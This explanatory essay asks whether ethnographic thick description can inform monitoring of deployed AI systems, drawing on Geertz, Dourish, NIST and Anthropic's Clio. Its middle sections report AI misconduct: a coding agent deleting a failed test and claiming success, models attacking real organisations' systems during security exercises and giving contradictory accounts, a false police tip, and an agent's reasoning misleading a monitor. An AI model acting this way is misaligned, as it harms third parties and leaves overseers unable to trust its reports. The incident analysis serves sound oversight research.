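# Can thick ethnographic description scale to monitoring deployed AI systems?

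## What are thick description and deployment monitoring?

Thick description is an account of behaviour that includes the intentions, conventions and setting that give the behaviour its meaning for the people involved. A thin description records only what someone observably did. Anthropologists borrowed the distinction from philosophy in the 1970s, and it has since become a standard way to explain the aim of ethnography, which is the study of people by living among them for long periods, observing them, talking with them and writing interpretations of what they do.

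Deployment monitoring comes from software engineering. It means watching how an AI system behaves and how people use it after release, to find harm, misuse and failure. A popular chatbot has millions of conversations, far more than any staff could read, so developers rely on stored records, automated labels and counts. These work well for establishing what users typed and how often, but much less well for establishing why. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed using the anthropologists' approach for AI, though their proposals differ widely on who, or what, would do the interpreting.

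### Ryle's wink

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term "thick description" in 1968, with an example that the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz later made famous. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. The two movements would look identical on film. According to Geertz's *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), the winker differs in that he acts deliberately, addresses someone in particular, conveys a particular message, uses a code his group already shares, and does all this without the rest of the company knowing. Moving his eyelid and winking are a single act, because moving an eyelid on purpose where such a code exists is winking.

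Ryle then adds a third boy, who parodies the wink to amuse his friends. He makes the same movement, perhaps with a grimace, but the joke fails if his friends think he is really winking. If he is unsure of his talent, he may practise at home in front of a mirror, where he is rehearsing rather than winking or parodying. The original winker may also have been faking, to make onlookers believe in a conspiracy that did not exist. That would change the meaning of the parody and the rehearsal too, even though the eyelid movements would be the same. A sharper camera would not help distinguish these cases, because that requires knowing who was watching, what they believed, and what a wink means in that company.

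### What Geertz made of it

Ryle's boys are invented, so Geertz added a story from his field journal, recorded in Morocco in 1968, about events in 1912. Berber raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen could claim several times the value of his goods. The French, who were taking control of the area, had outlawed the pact, but a local captain told Cohen he could try to collect at his own risk. Cohen went out with a sheikh and a party of armed men and seized the herds of the robbers' tribe. After long talks, the tribe agreed to pay him five hundred sheep. When he drove them home, the French took him for a spy, jailed him and confiscated the animals. An accurate tally of the sheep at each stage would not show whether Cohen had taken part in a theft, the settlement of a debt or a rebellion. Geertz's analysis starts from the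 fact that Jews, Berbers and Frenchmen each interpreted the affair within a different frame, and that the trouble arose when those frames met.

Geertz drew several general claims from cases of this kind, and three matter for monitoring. The first is that the study of culture is an interpretive science "in search of meaning", not an experimental science looking for laws. On this view, the question about a parodied wink or a mock sheep raid is what people were expressing through it, such as ridicule, challenge, irony or anger.

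He also held that ethnographers start from interpretations rather than raw facts. What they call data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what they and their neighbours are up to. Whoever told the story of Cohen had already decided what the French captain meant. Geertz interpreted that telling, and his readers interpret his account. On this view, only members of a culture make first-order interpretations of it, and anthropologists make second-order or third-order ones. Much the same is true of a chatbot conversation. A user who describes a quarrel with her husband is already interpreting it, and a summary of the conversation adds another interpretation.

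The third claim is probably the hardest to reconcile with monitoring. Geertz wrote that the task of theory in ethnography is "not to generalize across cases but to generalize within them". He compared this to clinical diagnosis, in which a physician finds a frame that makes sense of one patient's symptoms together, without deriving them from a law or predicting who will fall ill next. Concepts from one study can be applied in another, and Geertz expected them to keep yielding defensible interpretations of new cases. But he called it "palpable nonsense" to suppose that a small town contains the nation in miniature. An ethnography therefore doesn't measure how common anything is, which is what most people running a monitoring system want to know. Critics have disputed some of Geertz's interpretations, but his account of ethnography's aim is still the one that writers on AI cite.

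### What an ethnographer does

Geertz gives the textbook list of ethnographic techniques: establishing rapport, choosing informants (the people who explain their world to the researcher), transcribing texts, recording genealogies, mapping fields and keeping a diary. He then says that technique is not what defines the work. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) writes that fieldwork typically involves living with a community for one to three years, joining in its daily life and taking meticulous notes, and concedes that this is impractical as a model for AI development. Geertz made three trips to Indonesia and four to Morocco between 1952 and 1972.

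A long stay in the field lets researchers discover their mistakes. An incident that made no sense in the first month may make sense after a wedding in the tenth, and the ethnographer can go back and reread the notes. That is why Geertz says that what the ethnographer does is write. Writing turns a passing event into an account that people can consult later. Geertz also acknowledges that the ethnographer has access only to the small part of social life that informants can help him understand.

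In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) treat thickness as a matter of degree. A description is thicker when it gives more of the context needed to locate a particular meaning. They reject the idea that thick means non-numerical. Plenty of qualitative data is thin, they point out, since otherwise nobody would need a theory of what makes one qualitative analysis thicker than another, and a set of numbers with enough variables can capture some thick elements. Length doesn't make a description thick either. The complete transcript of a two-hour chatbot session is long and contains no numbers, but it may still be quite thin. A single sentence explaining that the user was checking whether the chatbot would repeat what her doctor had told her that morning is thicker.

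Thin description is not a failing in itself. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) note that the anthropologist John Jackson valued it as a "baseline empiricism" from which inquiry can start. They also note that Annelise Riles, who studied phenomena scattered across many countries, thought anthropology had overemphasized thickness.

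### Turning text into labels

Qualitative coding, which means labelling passages of text by meaning or theme, falls between ethnographic writing and quantitative analysis. In a simple example from Kommers and colleagues, a researcher looking for signs of psychological distress in social media posts writes a paragraph describing how people punctuate when they are enraged, then scores each post from 0 (the behaviour is absent) to 3 (highly present). The written list of labels, with definitions and examples, is called the codebook. An expert usually writes it, but anyone trained to use it can apply it, often a student assistant.

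Coders can choose their labels in advance (deductive coding) or derive them from the material (inductive coding), and many studies do both. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine-learning systems in industries such as banking and e-commerce. They coded the transcripts with categories from an existing model of what machine-learning teams record. When remarks kept falling outside those categories, they coded inductively and extended the model, for instance by adding a category for the business results of a system's decisions.

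Coding makes text countable but discards most of what was particular about each passage. How thick the result is depends on what the coder had to know to apply the label. A coder can count exclamation marks while knowing almost nothing about the writer, but may need to know a great deal to decide whether a post is a joke between friends.

### Monitoring after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the fullest official treatment of monitoring. It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation. The case for monitoring is that tests before release take place in controlled settings, while the same model may respond differently to the same input and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.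 The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover a system's functions, infrastructure, interactions with people, security, compliance with rules and large-scale effects on society.

The raw material comes from a handful of sources:

- Conversation logs hold what the user wrote and what the system replied.
- Agent action logs cover AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and list steps such as commands run and files changed. They are harder to assemble than chat logs, because the parts of an agent system may run on many machines whose states nobody can record at the same instant.
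- User feedback includes ratings, complaints and surveys. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.
- Incident reports go into public databases such as those of the OECD and the Partnership on AI. Each database applies its own criteria, and workshop participants thought that incident monitoring leaned heavily on what the news happens to cover.

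Monitoring teams use a fairly stable set of tools on this material. A classifier is a model that assigns each conversation to a category, for example by flagging possible self-harm. Counts track how the categories change over time. Clustering, which Anthropic's tool Clio uses, groups similar conversations without predefined categories. Human reviewers then read some of the conversations that have been automatically flagged or sampled. How much they should read is unsettled. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, and cite the concern that human reviewers cannot keep pace with live systems.

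Even much older, simpler monitoring depends on context that the numbers lack. The systems that Leest and colleagues studied make decisions such as whom to offer a loan, and they "fail silently", making wrong decisions without crashing. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked summary statistics of the model's predictions, and teams in four tracked outcomes such as conversion rates. When a statistic shifts, the cause may be a corrupted data feed or a sales campaign, and engineers can't tell which from the statistic alone. They call the team upstream or ask someone who knows the business. This is far from ethnography, but the engineers are also using context to work out what an observation means, as an ethnographer does when telling a wink from a twitch.

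Different parties monitor deployed AI systems. A model's developer may hold the logs of its own products but often cannot see how another company, the deployer, uses the model in an application unless that company shares the information. Outside evaluators and academic researchers depend largely on what developers and deployers are willing to release. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may have no central party to monitor them. NIST's workshop participants repeatedly asked who should be responsible for monitoring, and NIST's report does not settle the question.

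Monitoring rules are ahead of monitoring methods. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that the European Union's AI Act introduces binding monitoring of systems after they reach the market, and Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, for the continuous monitoring requirements on US federal agencies. Their report catalogues gaps rather than prescribing a method, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sorted this material by qualitative coding, with two reviewers and a published codebook, and placed the question "How to detect when a model becomes stale?", for example, under functionality. Interactions between people and systems made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. They list a limited understanding of what users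 intend as one gap under that heading, and elsewhere record repeated calls for guidance on field studies, so people who monitor AI systems have been asking for something closer to thick description, though not by that name.

### How thickness came into AI

The term "thick alignment" came from Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology who had led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She gave two lectures on it in 2023, one at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing and one at Oxford. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Nelson argued that the field had treated it too narrowly, as a technical problem of encoding values in a model, and she called this thin alignment. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* reports that her alternative would analyse AI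 systems through "description & contextual analysis", with attention to use cases, incentives, power and meaning. She credited Geertz, a founding professor of the school where she now works.

*Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026) uses companion chatbots as an example. Nelson supposes that their developers had minimally aligned them, in that a range of inputs gave fairly reliable outputs. People then turned to chatbots for therapy and company, and she says that in some cases this led to self-harm and suicide. She thinks developers taking a thick approach would have expected such uses as ordinary human behaviour and faced the questions they raise early on, though she does not claim that this would have prevented every harm. Her argument supports richer deliberation, mostly before release, but it does not include a procedure for reading logs, so one would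 still have to be developed.

Later writers use "thick" in several senses. Qadri and colleagues asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures, first alone and then together in workshops. Participants applied many criteria besides accuracy, drawing on their own experience and on how others talk about their societies. The researchers concluded that evaluation needs both thick and thin methods, and that the communities concerned should help decide what to measure. *Too much alignment; not enough culture* (2025) applies the idea to the model instead of the analyst. It calls for "thick outputs", answers that carry deeper cultural meaning and are not just correct on the surface. Schmer-Galunder uses Nelson's phrase to attack the assumption that developers can infer people's values from their behaviour. An online essay, *Thin Alignment Can't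 Solve Thick Problems*, uses almost the same vocabulary but takes it from the moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who was concerned with ethical concepts, not fieldwork.

Kommers and colleagues go furthest towards automation, proposing that language models should write thick descriptions, acting as "cultural critics at scale". Their most concrete suggestion is for a model to write a new codebook for each situation and apply it, while professional human coders work through a subset of the same material as a check. Their position paper reports no trial of this scheme.

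Their proposal conflates two questions: whether thick methods can be combined with monitoring, and whether they can be automated. An ethnographer who spends a month with twenty users whose conversations a classifier has flagged combines thick methods with monitoring, without any machine interpretation. A model that writes a paragraph about the likely meaning of each of a million conversations would be an attempt at automation, though it would spend no time among the users and could not ask them anything. Evidence that the combination works would not show that automation does, nor would a failure of automation count against the combination.

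## How much of intent and context can be read from a system's logs?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot at 5:30 p.m. for the exact message to send their partner at 6:00. At 6:10 the user pastes in the partner's answer and asks what to send back, then does the same with each new reply until 9:00. The log would contain every word the user and the chatbot exchanged, with the times, and would be an excellent thin description of the evening.

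At least four different kinds of people could have left that log. The user might be anxious and rehearse difficult conversations because unrehearsed ones go badly. They might be living in a second language and not trust their own grammar or tone. They might be a novelist drafting a scene in which a couple quarrel by text message, in which case the partner is fictional. Or they might be a manipulator looking for whatever words will keep the partner from leaving. A monitoring team would want to leave the novelist alone and might want to step in with the manipulator, so it needs to tell them apart. The evidence that could help is in three places.

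| Reading | In the conversation | In the account's history | Outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person rehearsing | Requests for reassurance; questions about whether a draft sounds angry | Similar requests before calls to a doctor or an employer | Whether the user sent the messages as written; what friends know of the user's worries |
| Second-language speaker | Questions about idioms in the partner's replies; drafts in two languages | Help with letters to a landlord or a school | The language the couple speak at home |
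| Novelist | Changes to the partner's replies as well as to the user's messages | Earlier chapters with the same names | A manuscript, and no partner |
| Manipulator | Stated aims, such as making the partner feel too guilty to go out | The same script with several partners | The partner's own account |

The conversation is the easiest place to look, but most of the signs in it fit more than one reading. A manipulator may also ask whether a draft sounds angry, because an angry message might not work. Anyone can say the messages are for a novel, and a real novelist has no particular reason to mention it. A stated aim would be the clearest sign, but users can get a message written without stating one. Six o'clock could be the end of the partner's shift, the time the couple agreed to talk, or the time when the scene is set.

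The account's history helps more. Chalmers (2004), in *A Historical View of Context*, argued that people's past dealings with other people, media and tools are part of their present context. On that view, an earlier chapter of the novel is part of the context of the six o'clock message. History also helps with organised misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations, including scams and surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An operation that runs for weeks probably leaves far more evidence than one evening does. But someone's history with a chatbot doesn't give a monitoring team the history of their relationship. Two people may also share an account, and privacy limits how far the team can link conversations.

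The remaining evidence is outside the log. The partner has the most to lose if the user is a manipulator, but never uses the system and appears in the log only through the replies the user chose to paste in. The partner's view also helps determine what the user was doing. If both of them know that the chatbot is writing one side and find it funny, the exchange is closer to Ryle's parodied wink than to manipulation. The readings can also overlap, because someone who controls a partner may sincerely think of themselves as anxious and may in fact be anxious.

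People who build monitoring tools know about this limit. The developers of Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool, say it cannot determine intent. Researchers who searched chatbot conversations for signs of disempowerment rated the conversations for the potential for disempowerment rather than for confirmed harm.

### Two ideas of context

The computer scientist Paul Dourish (2004), in *What we talk about when we talk about context*, argued against the idea of context behind one obvious remedy, which is to attach more information to each log, such as the user's age, first language and location. He was writing about context-aware computing, meaning systems that sense and respond to features of the settings in which people use them, such as a phone that silences itself in a meeting. In his view, their designers took a "representational stance", treating context as information that a machine can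 store. They assumed that a designer can list in advance which facts count as context, that the list stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that context is separate from the activity going on inside it.

Dourish argues instead that people produce context as they act. A fact becomes context when it is relevant to what someone is doing, so nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. In the six o'clock messages, the user's first language is context if the trouble is an idiom, but not if it is jealousy. Participants also change the context. Once the partner writes back "did you write this yourself?", the quarrel becomes about the chatbot's involvement, which had been irrelevant to it before.

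Engineers can build on the representational idea, which is a large advantage for a monitoring team. A field for first language would raise the odds of the second-language reading, and a field for past topics would raise the odds of the novelist reading. These fields may well be enough for rough questions about a million conversations, such as whether people who write in a second language ask for more help with personal messages. They fail when nobody thought to record the fact that matters, and adding fields doesn't fix this because there is always another unrecorded fact. Analysts are also tempted to rely on a field instead of interpreting the conversation, but a user whose profile lists Portuguese as a first language can still be a manipulator.

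If participants produce context as they go, as Dourish proposes, they produce some of it in the conversation, where a careful reader of the logs can follow it. Suppose the chatbot remarks that a draft might come across as controlling. The user may answer "oh no, change it", or may answer "good". Either reply shows how the user took the remark, and it appears directly after the remark in the log. A classifier that labels messages one at a time would miss this connection, and a cluster summary of a thousand similar conversations might too. A team that accepted Dourish's alternative would therefore keep exchanges whole and read how each side responds to the other's last turn before adding more fields to the log. It would still lack the part of the activity that takes place between the user and the partner.

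Monitoring is also part of the context that shapes what users write. A user who knows that classifiers scan conversations may type "this is for a novel" to influence the classifiers, even though the sentence reads as an explanation to the model.

Which facts count as context depends on who decides. In *Big Data, Context Cultures*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver (2015) introduced his article *The nice thing about context is that everyone has it*, which answers critics who had warned that large data sets lose their meaning out of context. Seaver had done research among developers of music recommenders. They cared about context too, but they disagreed with the critics about what it is, and used the word for things such as the time of day or what a listener was doing.

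Seaver's argument somewhat weakens the complaint that logs strip away context. A safety team already adds context, such as the age of an account, earlier warnings and known patterns of fraud. That team may read the six o'clock messages as a romance scam, while a family therapist would see a couple in trouble and a language teacher would see a learner. An ethnographer also selects context. It is more useful to ask a monitoring team which facts it consulted, and who chose them, than to accuse it of having no context.

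### What observers on site have found

Evidence from outside the logs usually comes from direct observation. Between April and December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied how people used generative AI at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed the office two days a week, followed internal message channels and held more than 40 long interviews. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) describes their early findings. Although the company had not ordered anyone to use the tools, staff took on tasks that had belonged to other people, and they sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and just before leaving their desks. Engineers spent time correcting work that colleagues had produced with AI.

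A usage log from such a company would show prompts at 12:50 and at the end of the day, and a product team could reasonably count them as a sign of popularity. Only someone who knew the office would know that people used to take breaks at those times. The AI tool's log would also omit the help that engineers gave their colleagues, much of it informal. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but it does show that a rise in use can mean something nobody would guess from the log alone.

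Asking people what they did is not a full substitute for watching them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 software developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason not to rely on interviews alone to fill the gaps in a log.

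Earlier studies of clinical AI had found similar results. Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics in Thailand between November 2018 and August 2019, where nurses photographed patients' eyes for a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from its first six months as too poor to grade. The researchers saw nurses there taking photographs in rooms they could not properly darken. They also learned that a patient whose image was rejected could have to travel to a distant hospital, so some nurses advised patients against joining the study. The system's logs contain no record of patients who stayed away.

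Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. In all three, the AI tools often disagreed with the doctors' first judgement and gave no reasons. Doctors in only one department regularly incorporated the tool's result into their final decision, after critically comparing it with what they knew. A log showing that a doctor opened the AI's result and then filed a diagnosis could look the same in all three departments.

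Anyone in the room could have seen most of this context, such as that it was too bright or that it was lunchtime. Little of it was hidden meaning of the kind Geertz looked for in Morocco. A short visit or phone call might therefore recover much of what logs miss, without a year of fieldwork. But the people reading the logs won't arrange one unless they suspect that something is missing.

### One recorded action, several explanations

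AI agents seem easier to study than users. They act inside the systems that record them, and many write out their reasoning as they work, in what developers call a chain of thought. An investigator can compare an agent's actions with its written reasoning.

Even a log that includes the agent's reasoning may not settle what the agent intended. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent was asked to update a set of tests. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user, with a tick mark, that it had converted the tests. A person who did this might be hiding a failure or summarising carelessly at the end of a long job. The agent also remarked in its reasoning that most of the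 core functionality was intact, which fits either explanation.

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed more serious cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the first public account of them. Its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. At that stage, the company's investigators considered the incidents close to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake.

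Six weeks later Anthropic revised that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also added a fourth incident. The investigators now thought they should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". They had found both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm.

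The same line in a log, recording that a model had entered a stranger's system, could therefore stand for several things. It could be an honest mistake, if the model had weighed the evidence fairly and got it wrong. It could be recklessness, if the model had not cared enough to find out. It could also be deceit, if the model knew the target was real and wrote otherwise. The three incidents that the investigators studied in depth did not all come out the same way:

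- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its reasoning contained repeated statements that everything around it was simulated.
- An internal research model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded, wrongly, that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.
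- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's site and the name nearly matched the fictional one.

### How the investigators chose

The investigators mainly read each model's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic reports trusting this evidence, together with the models' answers to later questions, more than any other. But reading alone had produced the July account, so the investigators added tests that no ethnographer could perform on a person.

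One check on whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real was to show separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and ask whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. This counts heavily against an honest mistake, since the model could evidently recognise the signs outside the task. The same check on the internal research model found a smaller gap, 66% against 31%.

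They also re-ran the models from points partway through the incident with edited inputs. When they gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that its target was real, just before it committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. If believing in a simulation had been what allowed the harmful act, weakening that belief should have made the act rarer. It didn't, so recklessness is the better explanation here.

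Opus 4.7 responded to being told it lacked permission, rather than to evidence that the company was real. A record showing that the target was a long-established business made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two thirds of runs. A notice on the target's own system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had assumed it had permission and, according to the investigators, almost never questioned that assumption. They judged this reckless too, but less severely, because the model backed down once someone raised the question of permission.

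Deceit was the hardest explanation to test. When the investigators paused Mythos 5 and asked whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it then claimed in 56% of cases that everything was certainly simulated. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they cannot all be honest. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also gave signals that the environment was real at 19% of the actions in which the model called it simulated. The investigators regard this as weak evidence because the tools can invent explanations. They found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and no attempt to hide what it had done. The evidence neither proves deceit nor rules it out.

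These results have limits that matter to anyone copying the method. Anthropic was judging its own models, although it has engaged METR to investigate independently. Other models did much of the grading, and the investigators could not check all their grades by hand. An edited transcript never reproduces the original situation exactly, and small changes in a question's wording changed the answers. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader would tend to distort both sides of a comparison in the same way.

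The incidents also show that an agent's own account can mislead automated monitoring. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reads agents' reasoning along with their actions, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it treated the agent's talk of a simulation as true. When investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would not always help, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's own tests, reports that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence.

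Part of the explanation lay outside the incident logs. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, and the investigators suspect that this inclines the models to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, they found the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts because it believed, correctly, that a website was fake. Chalmers's point about personal history seems to hold for models as well, since the inference that looked strange in the incident had been correct in training.

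After an earlier search missed the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts by machine, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe. The scan could sort transcripts by what had happened in them, but investigators had to study a handful closely to work out why. They had not yet examined the fourth incident in the same depth.

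A smaller case from the same year shows how much a reader's understanding of an incident depends on whose record they read. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several actions that the company considers much less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in the police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

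Most readers would call those words a lie if a person had typed them. In the evaluation's log, they could equally be filler text in a practice exercise, which would make the act careless rather than deceitful. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the actions it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation fits the tip poorly, since no instruction barred Claude from using the form. The police's own record showed the tip as spam that nobody had forwarded. The police learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them in October.

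### Does "intent" mean the same thing for a model?

Investigators who describe an AI system's behavior as a mistake, recklessness or deceit are using words that people developed to describe each other. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. Its researchers had to ask what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they sometimes disagreed about that and about how to interpret the evidence.

One answer is that the word means much the same. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we can justifiably attribute beliefs and aims to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. By that standard, Opus 4.7 had something like a belief that it was authorised, because its behaviour changed when the investigators undermined that belief and hardly changed when they altered other facts. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something similar at OpenAI, in *Eval-production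 behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted performance substantially, upwards when the stated purpose was correct and downwards when it was wrong. How the agent interpreted its situation affected what it did, and ethnographers try to recover how people interpret theirs.

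The opposing answer starts from people's ability to answer the question "why?". In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe tied intentional action to that question and held that people normally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Opus 4.7's replies look different. In 75% of samples it answered that it was authorised, but when the investigators asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. The difference is suggestive but not decisive, because people also invent reasons afterwards and abandon them when questioned.

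Rerunning a model gives a stronger reason to doubt that a log shows its intent. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, which in a person would look like conscience. But when investigators replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs, and it is hard to tell which runs expressed its intention. If the intention lies in the model's general tendency rather than in any single run, a log is poor evidence of it, because it records only one run. Investigators cannot replay the user's evening, but they can find the user and ask, and they can check their reading against what they learn from the user's partner, language and perhaps a manuscript.

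The two sides don't need to agree in order to prevent a repeat. Both can accept that a clear note about permission would have stopped Opus 4.7, and that signs that the situation was real were not enough to stop Mythos 5. They disagree when the goal is a thick description. Even if a model's states don't amount to meaning, the people around it still supply plenty of meaning. The evaluators treated the Philadelphia tip as one output of a test, while the police, in a statement quoted by Fortune, spoke of "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

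## How do current tools read conversations and interview users at scale?

Developers have two ways to learn more than raw logs show without sending anyone to live among users. They can have a model read and describe every conversation, or have a model interview the users. Anthropic has published the most detail on both methods, so much of the public evidence comes from one company studying its own product.

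### How Clio works

Much of this work builds on Clio, a pipeline that Anthropic introduced in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It takes in raw conversations and gives analysts a map of what people use the chatbot for.

Clio first extracts "facets" from each conversation. An ordinary program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a model answers a question about the conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, in a sentence or so. Clio converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups the embeddings with k-means clustering, which places k centres among them, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands.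 Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly.

A model then reads a sample of the one-sentence answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, called the cluster summary. Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, so an analyst can start from a few dozen headings and work down. The analyst can browse the clusters as a map or a tree and colour the map by another facet, such as language or the share of requests the chatbot refused.

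Which conversations count as similar depends largely on the facet question. If the question is about the topic, the anxious user's six o'clock messages and the novelist's quarrel scene could easily end up in the same cluster. A question about how the user phrases requests might separate them, but someone has to think to ask it.

Each step also rewrites the output of the step before, so meaning can be lost early. *Clio* includes an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A player of the online game Roblox asked why their crew would want ranked matches when the top crews were online. They told the chatbot not to give them "generic stuff" like skill improvement, and typed "skill improvement" in alternating small and capital letters, which people do online to mock what someone says. This is close to what Ryle's third boy did when he parodied a wink. The model's summary,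 the first step, kept the request for reasons other than skill improvement but lost the mockery. The cluster title was about advice on gaming strategies and rankings, and the top level of the hierarchy placed the conversation under creating and analysing media and entertainment.

Clio has four privacy layers. Anthropic instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out private information. Clio then discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or conversations. The model that summarises each cluster is also told to omit private information, and another model then removes any cluster whose summary still contains some. Private information includes details that could identify a single person or a small group, such as a village of a hundred people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the summaries that analysts would see.

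For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster to the accounts behind it and read flagged conversations. So people still read logs closely, but mostly those of users already under suspicion.

### What Clio's tests establish

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 artificial chats, which Claude wrote in 15 languages on subjects from 20 categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It reconstructed the original categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of chats, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the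 artificial chats.

This is good evidence that Clio can tell what conversations are about in many languages, but it has little bearing on whether Clio can tell what users mean. Claude wrote each chat to fit a topic, so no real user was joking, testing the chatbot or hiding a purpose.

Reviewers read 200 real conversations beside Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the failures were in long conversations on several subjects. In these, the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. An analyst who read only the summaries would therefore think users' requests were slightly more harmful overall than they were.

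Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The two automated systems broadly agreed about which kinds of conversation look concerning, but they could still share a mistake, and cluster averages can hide disagreements about single conversations. The researchers treated the model's ratings as the truth for this comparison because, in a separate check on the same 200 conversations, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ones.

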